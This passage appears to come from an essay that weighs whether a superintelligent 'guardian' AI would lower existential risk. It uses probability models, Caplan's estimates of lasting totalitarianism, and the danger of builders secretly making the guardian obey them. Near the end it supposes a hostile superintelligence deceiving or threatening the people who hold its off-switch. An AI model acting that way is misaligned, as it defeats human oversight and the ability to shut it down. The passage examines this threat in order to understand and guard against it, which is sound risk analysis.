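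Suppose that any superintelligence, including the guardian, has a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and that *s* is still 0.05. If there would otherwise be only one release, adding a guardian raises the total risk from 10 per cent to 14.5 per cent. If there would otherwise be ten independent releases, the guardian lowers the risk from 65 per cent to 14.5 per cent, because the world takes one gamble instead of ten. Yudkowsky's Sysop would similarly stop people from taking further risks. If all ten were built with the same methods and would therefore succeed or fail together, the risk without a guardian would be only 10 per cent, and adding one would again raise it to 14.5 per cent.

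The guardian also has to be safer than the best available alternative, which might be a treaty rather than unguarded release. If a treaty could keep the risk to 10 per cent, *g* would have to be below about 0.05. Goertzel's argument therefore depends heavily on his premise that nobody can halt technology. If people can halt the dangerous part of it for long enough, the case for a Nanny becomes much weaker.

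### Safe from everything except the guardian

A guardian could also work as its owners intended and leave everyone else under their rule forever. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what could make a totalitarian government last. He noted that such governments have often relaxed after the leader died, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. The new leaders could see that freer countries were richer, and some lost faith in their own system. The leaders of a world government would have no freer countries to compare with their own, and better surveillance would help them find their opponents.

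Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He said he would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number didn't fall at all. He admitted that these were rough guesses. But his reasons for concern apply even more strongly to an AI guardian, which needn't age or have a successor and could watch everyone without relying on informers who might change sides.

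The builders could seize power through the guardian by secretly programming it to obey them. Goertzel replied that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. I think that is a better reason to hide the password than to leave it out. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is more sensible. In his 2015 reply to Bostrom, he criticised what he saw as elitism in both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and said Yudkowsky openly suggested that it might be best for a small group to develop advanced AI in secret. Secrecy would make the design harder to steal, but would also prevent outsiders from checking whom the guardian obeyed.

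*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI-enabled autocracies among the developments that could force hard-to-reverse decisions on people in rapid succession. Permanent rule of this kind would be grave harm, but it has to be counted separately from *g* because the guardian wouldn't have malfunctioned. If *m* is the chance that a working guardian leads to permanent misrule, and *c* is how bad that would be compared with the original catastrophe, a guardian is worthwhile only if

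g + (1 − g)[s + (1 − s)mc] < r

With the same illustrative values for *r* and *s*, the highest acceptable *g* falls from about 0.26 to 0.18 if *m* is 0.2 and misrule is half as bad as the catastrophe. If *m* is 0.25, the figure Caplan gave for a world with a single government, and misrule is as bad as the catastrophe, *g* has to be below about 0.02.

People could reduce *m* by keeping a way to switch the guardian off. But a hostile superintelligence could then deceive or threaten the people who held the switch, which would be easier than defeating the guardian itself. Requiring many people in different countries to agree would make this harder, but it would also delay stopping a guardian that had gone wrong.
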